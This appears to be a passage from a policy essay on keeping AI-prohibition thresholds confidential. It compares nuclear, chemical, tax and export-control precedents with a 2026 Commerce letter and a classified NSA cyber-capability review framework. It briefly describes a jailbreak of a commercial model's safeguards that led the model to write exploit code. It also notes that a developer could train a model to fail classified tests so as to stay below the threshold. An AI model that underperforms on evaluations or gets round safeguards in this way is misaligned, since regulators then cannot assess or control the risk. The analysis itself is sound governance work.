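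A government in this position could propose a restriction broad enough to cover the method without identifying it, such as a lower compute limit for a whole class of training. This would also stop some harmless work, and the rival might still be suspicious unless the government could safely wait to propose it at a scheduled review of the limits.

Rivals have better reasons to keep other kinds of information confidential. Deeks points out that secrecy towards outsiders can make two governments more open with each other. The United States and Russia, for instance, might discuss the number and nature of certain nuclear weapons only in private. Their arms control treaties still had public limits. If Anyone Builds It notes that the 1991 START treaty allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads on a total of 1,600 missiles and bombers. Under New START, a later treaty, the two countries published the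 limits and overall totals but exchanged more detailed data about individual weapons in confidence.

A rival sometimes knows more about a government's weapons than some of that government's own officials do. During arms talks that began in 1969, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet side's civilians, who weren't cleared to hear about them. A classified AI annex could similarly let Chinese inspectors know the American limit while most members of the US Congress did not.

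The United States and China could follow New START's example by publishing the compute limit and exchanging confidential declarations about the location of their chips and the purpose and progress of each large training run. Under a similar provision in the earlier version of the MIRI treaty, the international agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. It would then give every member enough information to judge whether the violation had occurred.

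If the limit were secret, the agency could not prove a violation to other members without revealing the limit. If the United States accused China of training a model with twice the permitted compute, other members could check the evidence about the size of the run but not whether that size was illegal. They would have to trust one of the two rivals, or the agency, while the coalition was asking them to support sanctions or even an attack on a data centre.

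## How do regulators give firms confidential rules?

Once governments have agreed on a confidential limit, each must tell the companies that have to obey it. American regulators have long given private instructions to nuclear plants, chemical sites, taxpayers and exporters. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent such an instruction to Anthropic, which took two of the world's most capable AI models offline within hours.

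### How a private rule binds a company

The most complete systems have five steps:

1. The legislature passes a public law that tells an agency to set a standard and lets it restrict who may read the details.
2. The agency publishes a rule that creates the duty but leaves the details to a separate document.
3. The agency sends that document to each company, which may show it only to staff who have passed background checks and need it for their work.
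4. The company writes a plan for complying, and inspectors check it.
5. If the company falls short, the agency can punish it for breaking the public rule, because it can prove that the company had the details. Anyone who leaks them also faces penalties.

Officials can also write directly to one company. This is quicker, but nobody else learns what the company has to do.

### The attackers a nuclear plant must defeat

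The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian reactors, follows all five steps. Each power plant must be able to defeat an imagined attack called the design basis threat. The NRC's public regulation describes attackers who are well trained, willing to kill or die, and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They may have an accomplice on the staff and may bring a vehicle bomb by land or water.

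The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not publish how many attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop, their exact weapons or the size of their bomb. It protects those details as Safeguards Information, a legal category for plant security. Readers need a work-related reason and a background check that includes FBI records. The details determine how many guards a plant needs and how strong its barriers must be. The NRC sends a team of mock attackers to test each plant at least once every three years.

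Every operator gets the same details before it has to comply, and a company that wants to build a new plant can get them once its staff pass the checks. Secrecy also protects the plants, since a terrorist who knew how many attackers the guards were ready for could bring more. An AI compute limit would be less immediately useful to a hostile reader.

Some of the details have become public. Newspapers and watchdog groups reported that before the September 2001 attacks, plants had to plan for only three outside attackers. In April 2003, the NRC, without asking for public comment, ordered plants to plan for a stronger threat. Two years later, Congress told the NRC to hold a public rulemaking.

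The private part of the process gave the industry an advantage. In 2006 Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that NRC staff had sent plant operators a draft description of the new threat and later removed some weapons that the industry had objected to. NRC officials said they made the changes after further analysis of intelligence, but the GAO thought the process created at least the appearance of industry influence. Voters could not judge who was right. Officials who consulted six AI companies about a classified limit would invite the same suspicion.

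Outsiders could still challenge the public part of the regulation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which campaigns against a nearby Californian plant, objected that the 2007 version did not require plants to defend themselves against hijacked aircraft. In Public Citizen v. NRC (2009), the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled against them, accepting the NRC's view that the military and aviation authorities were responsible for stopping planes, while plants had to limit the damage from fires and explosions.

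The groups lost, but they could bring the case because the public outline showed that aircraft were left out. They would have found it much harder to argue that the NRC had assumed too few attackers without knowing the number. If a government published the kinds of danger an AI ban covered but classified the numbers, critics could likewise sue over a missing danger but not over a lax limit.

### Public quantities and private tiers

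From 2007 to 2023, the Department of Homeland Security regulated chemical sites that terrorists might attack or steal from. It published a list of about 300 chemicals with a screening quantity for each. For example, a site with at least 2,500 pounds of chlorine had to report it, because an attacker might release the gas. The owner had 60 days to fill in an online questionnaire.

The department fed the answers into a risk model and told the owner by letter whether the site was high-risk. Letters to high-risk sites also gave the site's tier, one of four, and higher tiers needed stronger security. Only trained people with a need to know could see a site's tier. More than 40,000 sites reported over the life of the programme, but only about 3,200 were high-risk when it ended.

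A low public compute figure could serve the same purpose for AI, because a new company would know when to contact the regulator without first needing a security clearance.

This works only if people look up the figure. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The depot had stored far more ammonium nitrate than the screening quantity but had never reported it to the department.

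Hiding part of the system also made errors harder for site owners to find. In 2011 the department found that its model had used some wrong data and reviewed about 500 sites. It moved well over 100 to a lower tier and released about 100 more from the programme. The owners of those sites had been paying for security that the department's own method did not require. They could not have found the error themselves, because they could see their tier but not the full calculation.

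More than 3,000 sites removed chemicals or cut their stocks, in some cases to escape regulation. The department welcomed this form of threshold engineering because a site with less chlorine can release less.

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The department could no longer require reports or inspect sites, and the tiers it had assigned by private letter lost their force, because the letters bound companies only while the public law behind them was in effect.

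### IBM and the secret tax ruling

A company planning a deal can ask the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) how it would tax the deal. The answer, called a private letter ruling, applies only to the company that asked. Until the 1970s the IRS published very few of these rulings. Large law and accounting firms handled many applications and kept files of the answers, so their clients knew how officials interpreted the law while other taxpayers had to guess.

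In April 1955 Remington Rand, an early computer maker, asked the IRS whether it owed a federal sales tax on certain machines. The IRS replied within two days that it did not. IBM sold competing machines and was paying the tax, so in July it asked for the same ruling. The IRS took more than two years to answer, then refused. It also withdrew Remington Rand's ruling, but only for future sales, so Remington Rand never had to pay for the years in between.

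IBM sued, and in 1965 the US Court of Claims ordered a refund of about $13 million because the IRS had treated IBM and a direct competitor differently. IBM could prove this only because it had found out about its rival's ruling. Later courts have interpreted the decision narrowly, and a taxpayer generally still cannot rely on someone else's ruling.

Tax Analysts and Advocates, a campaign group, then sued for access to the rulings under the Freedom of Information Act and largely won. In 1976 Congress opened the rulings to the public by statute. The IRS must remove names, other identifying details and trade secrets before releasing them. Other taxpayers cannot cite a ruling as precedent, but they can read it and see what the IRS is likely to accept.

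Under an AI ban, laboratories would ask similar questions, such as whether further training of an old model counts as a new run. The MIRI draft lets its Research Controls division keep the answers private, but a rule like the 1976 statute would make most of them public. Such a rule would work less well where only one laboratory uses a method, because readers could identify the laboratory even without its name. Congress accepted a similar argument in 1999 for advance pricing agreements, in which the IRS and a multinational company agree on how to divide the company's profits between countries. Those agreements stay confidential, and the public gets an annual summary.

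### Letters to exporters

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a specified export without any general rule. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS can do this confidentially. Its regulations allow officials to give the order by telephone if they follow up in writing within two working days.

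The letters let BIS act before a shipment leaves, but the regulations set few requirements for what a letter must contain. The letters to Nvidia in 2022 and 2025 named particular chips and covered future chips that reached similar performance, so its engineers could work out which new designs would need a licence. Nvidia told its investors about both letters. In May 2025 BIS wrote to all three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to restrict their sales to China. None of them could take Chinese customers from the others while the restriction lasted, and BIS withdrew it in July.

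Anthropic's letter named two models and gave no performance level, and no other AI developer is known to have received one like it.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

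Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. After a series of tense phone calls on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever they were, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, among them some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

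The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, including American customers.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

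Neither ground clearly covered what Anthropic was doing. Its customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, while the model stays on servers. BIS had told companies in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely in this way was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The military-intelligence regulation also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered the whole world.

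Even so, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the general legal framework was at least plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Mayer Brown agreed that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person.

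### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI chief, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials had also told Anthropic the release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, under which developers voluntarily show new models to the government.

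Sources close to Anthropic disputed this. One told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

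The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said it had found only a few minor, already known flaws. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that the model had also written code to exploit one flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including rivals' models and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

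Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it described its tests publicly, while the government did not publish its own. If Anthropic was right, a general rule based on what the jailbreak had revealed would have covered most of the leading models on sale. The government could reply that the underlying model was far more capable than the others, so a better jailbreak might unlock much more. That would be a reasonable reason to treat Fable 5 differently, but nobody could check whether it was the government's actual reason.

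The official reasons were not fully consistent either. Officials mostly talked about the jailbreak, but the regulation they cited concerned foreign military intelligence. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Improving filters would address jailbreaks, but addressing Chinese access would mean checking customers. The letter did not specify what would satisfy officials, so Anthropic had to discuss it with them.

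### From the leak to the withdrawal

Anthropic announced the order on the day the letter arrived, Reuters had seen a copy by Monday, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. The government probably could not have kept the order secret, because Anthropic had to explain to a very large number of customers why their software had stopped working.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, who would decide, and how other developers could tell whether their models might be restricted next. They requested answers by 26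 June and offered to hold a classified discussion if necessary.

That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which Axios describes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in Annex A of the letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained restricted.

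The annex exempted named organisations, and other customers had no published criteria for qualifying. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, was not named. It had sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls completely, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another developer could not tell whether a filter had to block 99% of attempts, or whether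 95% with the same promises would have been enough.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said the Commerce Department had based it on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they did not need to. He said evaluating models was the job of the department's own testing centre. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre have since tested both the original and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong.

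### Comparing the methods

| | Nuclear threat details | Chemical risk tiers | Tax rulings before 1976 | Anthropic's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Operators get the details before they must comply | Public quantities show who must report, and a letter gives the tier | Only the company that asks gets an answer | Named two models and took effect at once |
| Equal treatment | Same details for every plant | Same risk model for every site, errors included | Competitors could get opposite answers | Restricted one developer |
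| Appeal | An operator can ask for a hearing on an order | An owner could ask for a new decision after cutting stocks | A company could pay the tax and sue for a refund | Mostly negotiation, with little access to the courts |
| Leaks | Press reports of rough numbers | Tiers protected, quantities public | Large firms collected the rulings | In the press within four days |
| New entrants | Can get the details after background checks | Could look up the quantities | Had to hire a firm with good files | Had no standard to look up |

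Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic clear notice that it needed a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was less useful for later models than the letters Nvidia received, because it didn't specify the level of ability at which a licence became necessary. If officials add to a list of illegal models after each release, the list can stop a company from selling a dangerous system but not from building it.

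**Equal treatment.** Anthropic's competitors kept selling their models during the 18 days, much as Remington Rand sold computers without the tax that IBM was paying. But on 26 June, OpenAI released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The two rivals faced similar limits at about the same time, Anthropic under a legal order and OpenAI under a request, and customers had no common rule for comparing them. An independent inspector would have had particular reason to compare their treatment, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it.

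The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to consult the public and from most court review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, as Legion did. But according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped its case once it could use the models again, so no judge decided whether remote access to a model counts as an export. If officials can withdraw a private order as soon as the company makes concessions, they may never have to defend it in court.

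It made sense to keep the jailbreak secret until Anthropic had fixed it, because anyone who learned the technique could have used it the same day. The letter did not describe the technique, and its publication did no obvious harm to security. Publication let lawyers examine the legal grounds and helped four legislators ask precise questions. But a letter containing a dangerous threshold might leak just as fast if it forced a company to withdraw a popular product.

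**New entrants.** Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before a release. A start-up could learn that from the Anthropic case without learning what would trigger a letter. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a public scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would be based on how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easily others could find it. If the government adopted the scale, it would help newcomers, but they would be following a standard written largely by their biggest competitors.

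Some members of Congress want to keep the letters but limit how long they can stay secret. A bill introduced in April 2026, before the Anthropic case, would end each letter after 60 days unless BIS published it or turned it into a regulation, according to congress.wiki's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in June. The time limit would stop a private rule from becoming permanent, though it would not have helped Anthropic, whose controls lasted 18 days.

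BIS could also have acted in public from the start. Mayer Brown points out that the export rules have a holding category for technologies that are not yet on the control list. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would know them. Public rules can also take effect quickly. In November 2026, BIS published restrictions on remote access to chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). They took effect the same day, and a 60-day comment period followed.

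## What happened when the United States classified an AI threshold?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The order required officials to use classified tests to set a threshold for AI models that are unusually good at hacking. This is the closest real test of a classified threshold for an AI prohibition, although the order doesn't prohibit any model. Officials finished the accompanying rules by the start of August 2026 and have refused to publish them.

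### A threshold set by the NSA

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, and several other officials.

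The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get early access to strengthen their defences. The government helps choose these partners. The order puts the 30 days before the release to partners, not before the public launch as press reports often say, so the public could wait longer.

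The order is vague about how much of this is secret. It uses the word "classified" to describe the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats the threshold as classified too, but Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the framework, argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that the order classifies only the testing method. Officials are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but an assessment of one model need not include the threshold, so a company could learn that its model was covered without learning by how much.

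The order does not classify the framework. If courts applied Manes's clear-statement rule to executive orders as well as statutes, officials would have to publish the framework, and perhaps the threshold too.

In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Legislators can't judge whether the criteria are too narrow without seeing them.

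### Voluntary review or licensing?

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers can ignore the framework without breaking the law, and they can still sell a model that crosses the threshold. Fair notice therefore matters less here than it would under the Sanders bill.

When Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying that would chill free speech and innovation. PBS also quoted Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, who liked the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how the NSA would choose models. Trump may have had no lawful way to make the system mandatory. Just Security argued that a mandatory system would need authority from a statute, which the order does not invoke, and that courts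 would quickly block one without it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the beginnings of a workable system but regretted that it was optional.

Other critics thought companies had little real choice. They pointed to OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the government's request "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

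Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress lays out this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the testing programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

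They have a good case for GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed officials a finished product, delayed the full launch for 12 days and went ahead once the officials agreed, much as it would have under a licensing law. But officials had not yet finished the framework, so this is evidence of how the administration treats developers, not of what the framework requires. There is no public example of a developer refusing a review under the framework, so it is hard to say what would happen to one that did.

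### What leaked in August

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, but would not describe its contents or name anyone who had seen it. The next day officials went through it with a group of technology companies. They told the companies that they would not release it but would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

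Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the contents that same day, citing sources who had been briefed. They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one whose developer doesn't let people download it) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. During it, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access.

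That definition is about as vague as the ones in the Sanders bill. The classified threshold may be more precise, in which case only people who can read it know which models the framework covers. If it isn't, even the companies at the meeting may not know.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A developer with a model that was dangerously good at hacking could avoid the review by letting everyone download it, after which nobody could recall it. This matters little while the review is voluntary, but a mandatory ban with the same exclusion would encourage developers to choose the riskier kind of release. Officials may have had a good reason for excluding open models, and they would probably have had to give it if they had invited public comments, as the Commerce Department did on its chip rule.

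### Did secrecy favour the biggest companies?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cited. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. But companies not invited to the August meeting knew only what they read in the press, and some people in the industry worried that these companies would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling".

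In September critics began to complain of favouritism. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that secrecy put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and risked regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

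Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. Those companies would avoid a review that could delay each major release by a month, so in that respect the framework burdens the incumbents. Among smaller companies, those close to catching up have the most to lose. Their engineers need to know, and their investors will want to know, whether next year's model will require a secure site, access logs and a delay. Google can plan for these requirements because it helped edit the rules.

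Customers may also gain or lose, depending on which developer they buy from. Officials later disclosed that they had chosen the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. A hospital or bank that bought from one of the listed laboratories could get a powerful new model early and use it to find its own security flaws, while one that bought from a small developer probably could not.

All this supports the charge that the process favoured large companies. It does not show that their edits weakened the framework, because outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final text. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration about industry influence in October. The GAO once investigated a similar suspicion about the confidential security rules for nuclear plants. An auditor with the July draft, the companies'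 comments and the final text could investigate this one without publishing any of them.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four federal offices for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four offices had produced any records by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued.

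Its lawyers asked the court to order a response by 30 September. They argued that a later victory would not be useful. New models were already going through the review, and California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Businesses and investors were making irreversible commitments without being able to read the rules that governed them.

Public pressure was also growing, which Semafor linked partly to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and partly to the release of OpenAI's newest model, Astra. Without access to the framework, people could not tell whether the government's review was designed to catch a model capable of such an attack.

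The government's first response was 132 pages of records. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought they disclosed very little. He headlined his article *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) and added the subheading "Very partly". On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, which the same order created as a government clearinghouse for software flaws.

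All four offices replied on 30 October in a single letter. Officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, and they withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account and describes the index that came with the letter.

| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | Classified information, a secrecy provision in another statute, and privileged government communications |
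| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | Classified information, a secrecy provision in another statute, and confidential business information |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and noted that it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

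In the index, the earliest message about trusted partners dates from the day before OpenAI's restricted launch, and five weeks before the framework. Officials were therefore clearing partners before they had finished the rules for choosing them. Officials also identified the draft order as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Outsiders still do not know what that authority is, beyond the signed order's general reference to the Constitution and the laws of the United States.

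### Was the framework classified?

In August the White House official who confirmed that the framework was complete also defended the decision to withhold it. The official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them ..." Protect Democracy told the court that the text "appears to be unclassified", relying on this remark and on officials having shown the framework to private companies. Less than three months after the remark, the government withheld the framework as classified and wrote that disclosing it could cause "grave damage to national security".

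The official may have been speaking loosely in August. Officials may also have classified the framework later, which American rules allow under certain conditions, even after someone has requested the document. Or only some passages may be classified, such as any that mention the threshold. But according to the October letter, officials could not separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

The timing of the classification matters because companies had already seen the text. If officials classified it in August, anyone who read it at the meeting should have had a security clearance, and the people who described it to Axios may have broken the law. If officials classified it after the lawsuit began, they should explain why a document they had already shared outside the government had become dangerous to disclose.

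A judge could check this by reading the seven pages in private, as the judges in Gilmore did with the airport security directive. But courts seldom overrule officials on what to classify, and the government has other arguments, including the exemption for privileged communications, which covers internal deliberations. That exemption is a poor fit for a finished set of rules, given the Supreme Court's decision on working law in Sears, but it can also protect communications with the president.

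The government also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That statute mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it is an odd basis for withholding a framework that officials wrote themselves.

### The government's reasons

The administration has not published a full defence of its secrecy. The only sources for its reasons are the order, the October letter and a few remarks by officials.

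The case for hiding the tests is strongest when they measure hacking skills. A hostile government that read them could learn which skills worry the NSA and perhaps guess which American systems are vulnerable. A developer that read them could train its model to fail them and so stay below the threshold.

The names of the trusted partners are sensitive too. In the October letter, officials said they had derived the names from customer lists they had received in confidence for national security purposes. Secrecy also makes the partners safer, because a criminal group that knew which companies held an unreleased hacking model could try to steal it from the one with the weakest defences. Details of the secure sites where officials review models could also help a thief.

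Confidentiality may also persuade developers to take part, since they have to show officials valuable products before launch. The order requires suitable protection for their intellectual property. But the government can protect what companies hand over without hiding its own rules.

These reasons are much weaker for the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the decision to leave out open models. The length was in the public order from the start, and Axios published the other two on 4 August without any reported harm. Officials could have released the framework without the security arrangements. If the definition contains a classified score, they could have blacked out the score and published the rest.

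The government already had a more open way of testing models. The Commerce Department's testing centre works with developers before they release a model and tells the public what models can do, according to Gizmodo. The order instead gave the decision about covered models to an intelligence agency and left the Commerce Department in a consulting role.

### What a developer can find out

A developer can ask whether its model is covered. Axios reported that companies wanted answers while they were still developing their models. At the August meeting, however, officials reportedly encouraged them to submit models as close as possible to public release. That probably makes the test results more accurate, but a company then gets its answer only after paying for nearly all of the training. This is tolerable when the main consequence is a delay, but under a ban, a company whose model was covered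 would already have built an illegal system.

Newcomers have no public figure they can use to work out when to ask, whereas the owners of chemical sites could look up a screening quantity. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, argued that classified benchmarks and undisclosed thresholds could act as a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. The order makes a challenge harder still because it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

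The case offers little evidence on threshold engineering. The largest developers may know the threshold, but any developer can decline the review, so none has much reason to hold down its model's hacking score. If one did, outsiders could not detect it, because both the threshold and the scores are secret.

### Who can check the officials?

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security. One of them, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members routinely receive classified briefings. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published on 4 August, refers to "basic questions" about how the order would work. This suggests that private oversight had not given him the answers he wanted, though it does not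 prove that officials had refused to brief him.

Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors know how regulators define a violation. Under the framework, outsiders could not recognise an unfair decision. Conner imagines a president who makes one political party's national committee a trusted partner shortly before an election but leaves out the other, or who holds back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family has invested. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate. But the secrecy makes it very hard for the administration to show that it treats companies fairly, even if it does.

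The administration continued to make AI policy without releasing the framework. On 29 September it announced another executive order, this one on "super intelligence", and an agreement with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

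Congress may soon press harder. In the new Congress, Democrats will take over the House Judiciary Committee and the Senate's main investigations subcommittee, both of which can issue subpoenas. But on 20 November Trump signed Executive Order 14439, which the incoming chairs say threatens federal contractors with losing their contracts if they give Congress information without the president's approval. In a letter of 3 December, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) and their Senate counterpart called this witness intimidation and told Trump to withdraw the order. The letter was about contractors in general, but the order would also affect AI companies. For example, OpenAI has a contract with the Defense Department, and it is one of the few organisations outside the government that could tell Congress how officials changed the framework between the draft and the final version.

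By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the October refusal. As of early December, no ruling has been reported and the framework remains unpublished.

### Allied governments

America's allies had also been waiting for the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, which left allies to guess how the administration would carry out the policy. They had good reason to want written criteria, because the June controls on Anthropic had applied to foreigners everywhere, including citizens of allied countries.

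It was unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the framework's effect on sharing models with foreign governments as still unanswered. Protect Democracy describes the American review as a period of "exclusive access", but the order does not use the word "exclusive". If the framework does, Britain's AI Security Institute might have to wait until the Americans had finished, and a developer that wanted to show a model to both governments at once might have to turn one down.

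The United States may have told close allies more in private, since it shares a lot of intelligence with Britain and a few others. An international ban would require wider sharing, because each member would have to apply the same limit to its own companies. If the limit were based on hacking ability, each member would need both the American tests and the threshold score. Washington would have to give these to governments it doesn't normally trust with NSA secrets, or ask them to send their companies' unreleased models to the United States for testing.

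## Which arrangements combine public law with protected detail?

The American framework withholds almost everything, but a legislature drafting a ban could withhold much less. It could publish the limit and classify the evidence for it, publish a pass mark and withhold the test questions, put the limit in a classified annex, answer each company privately, or keep the limit secret until a fixed date.

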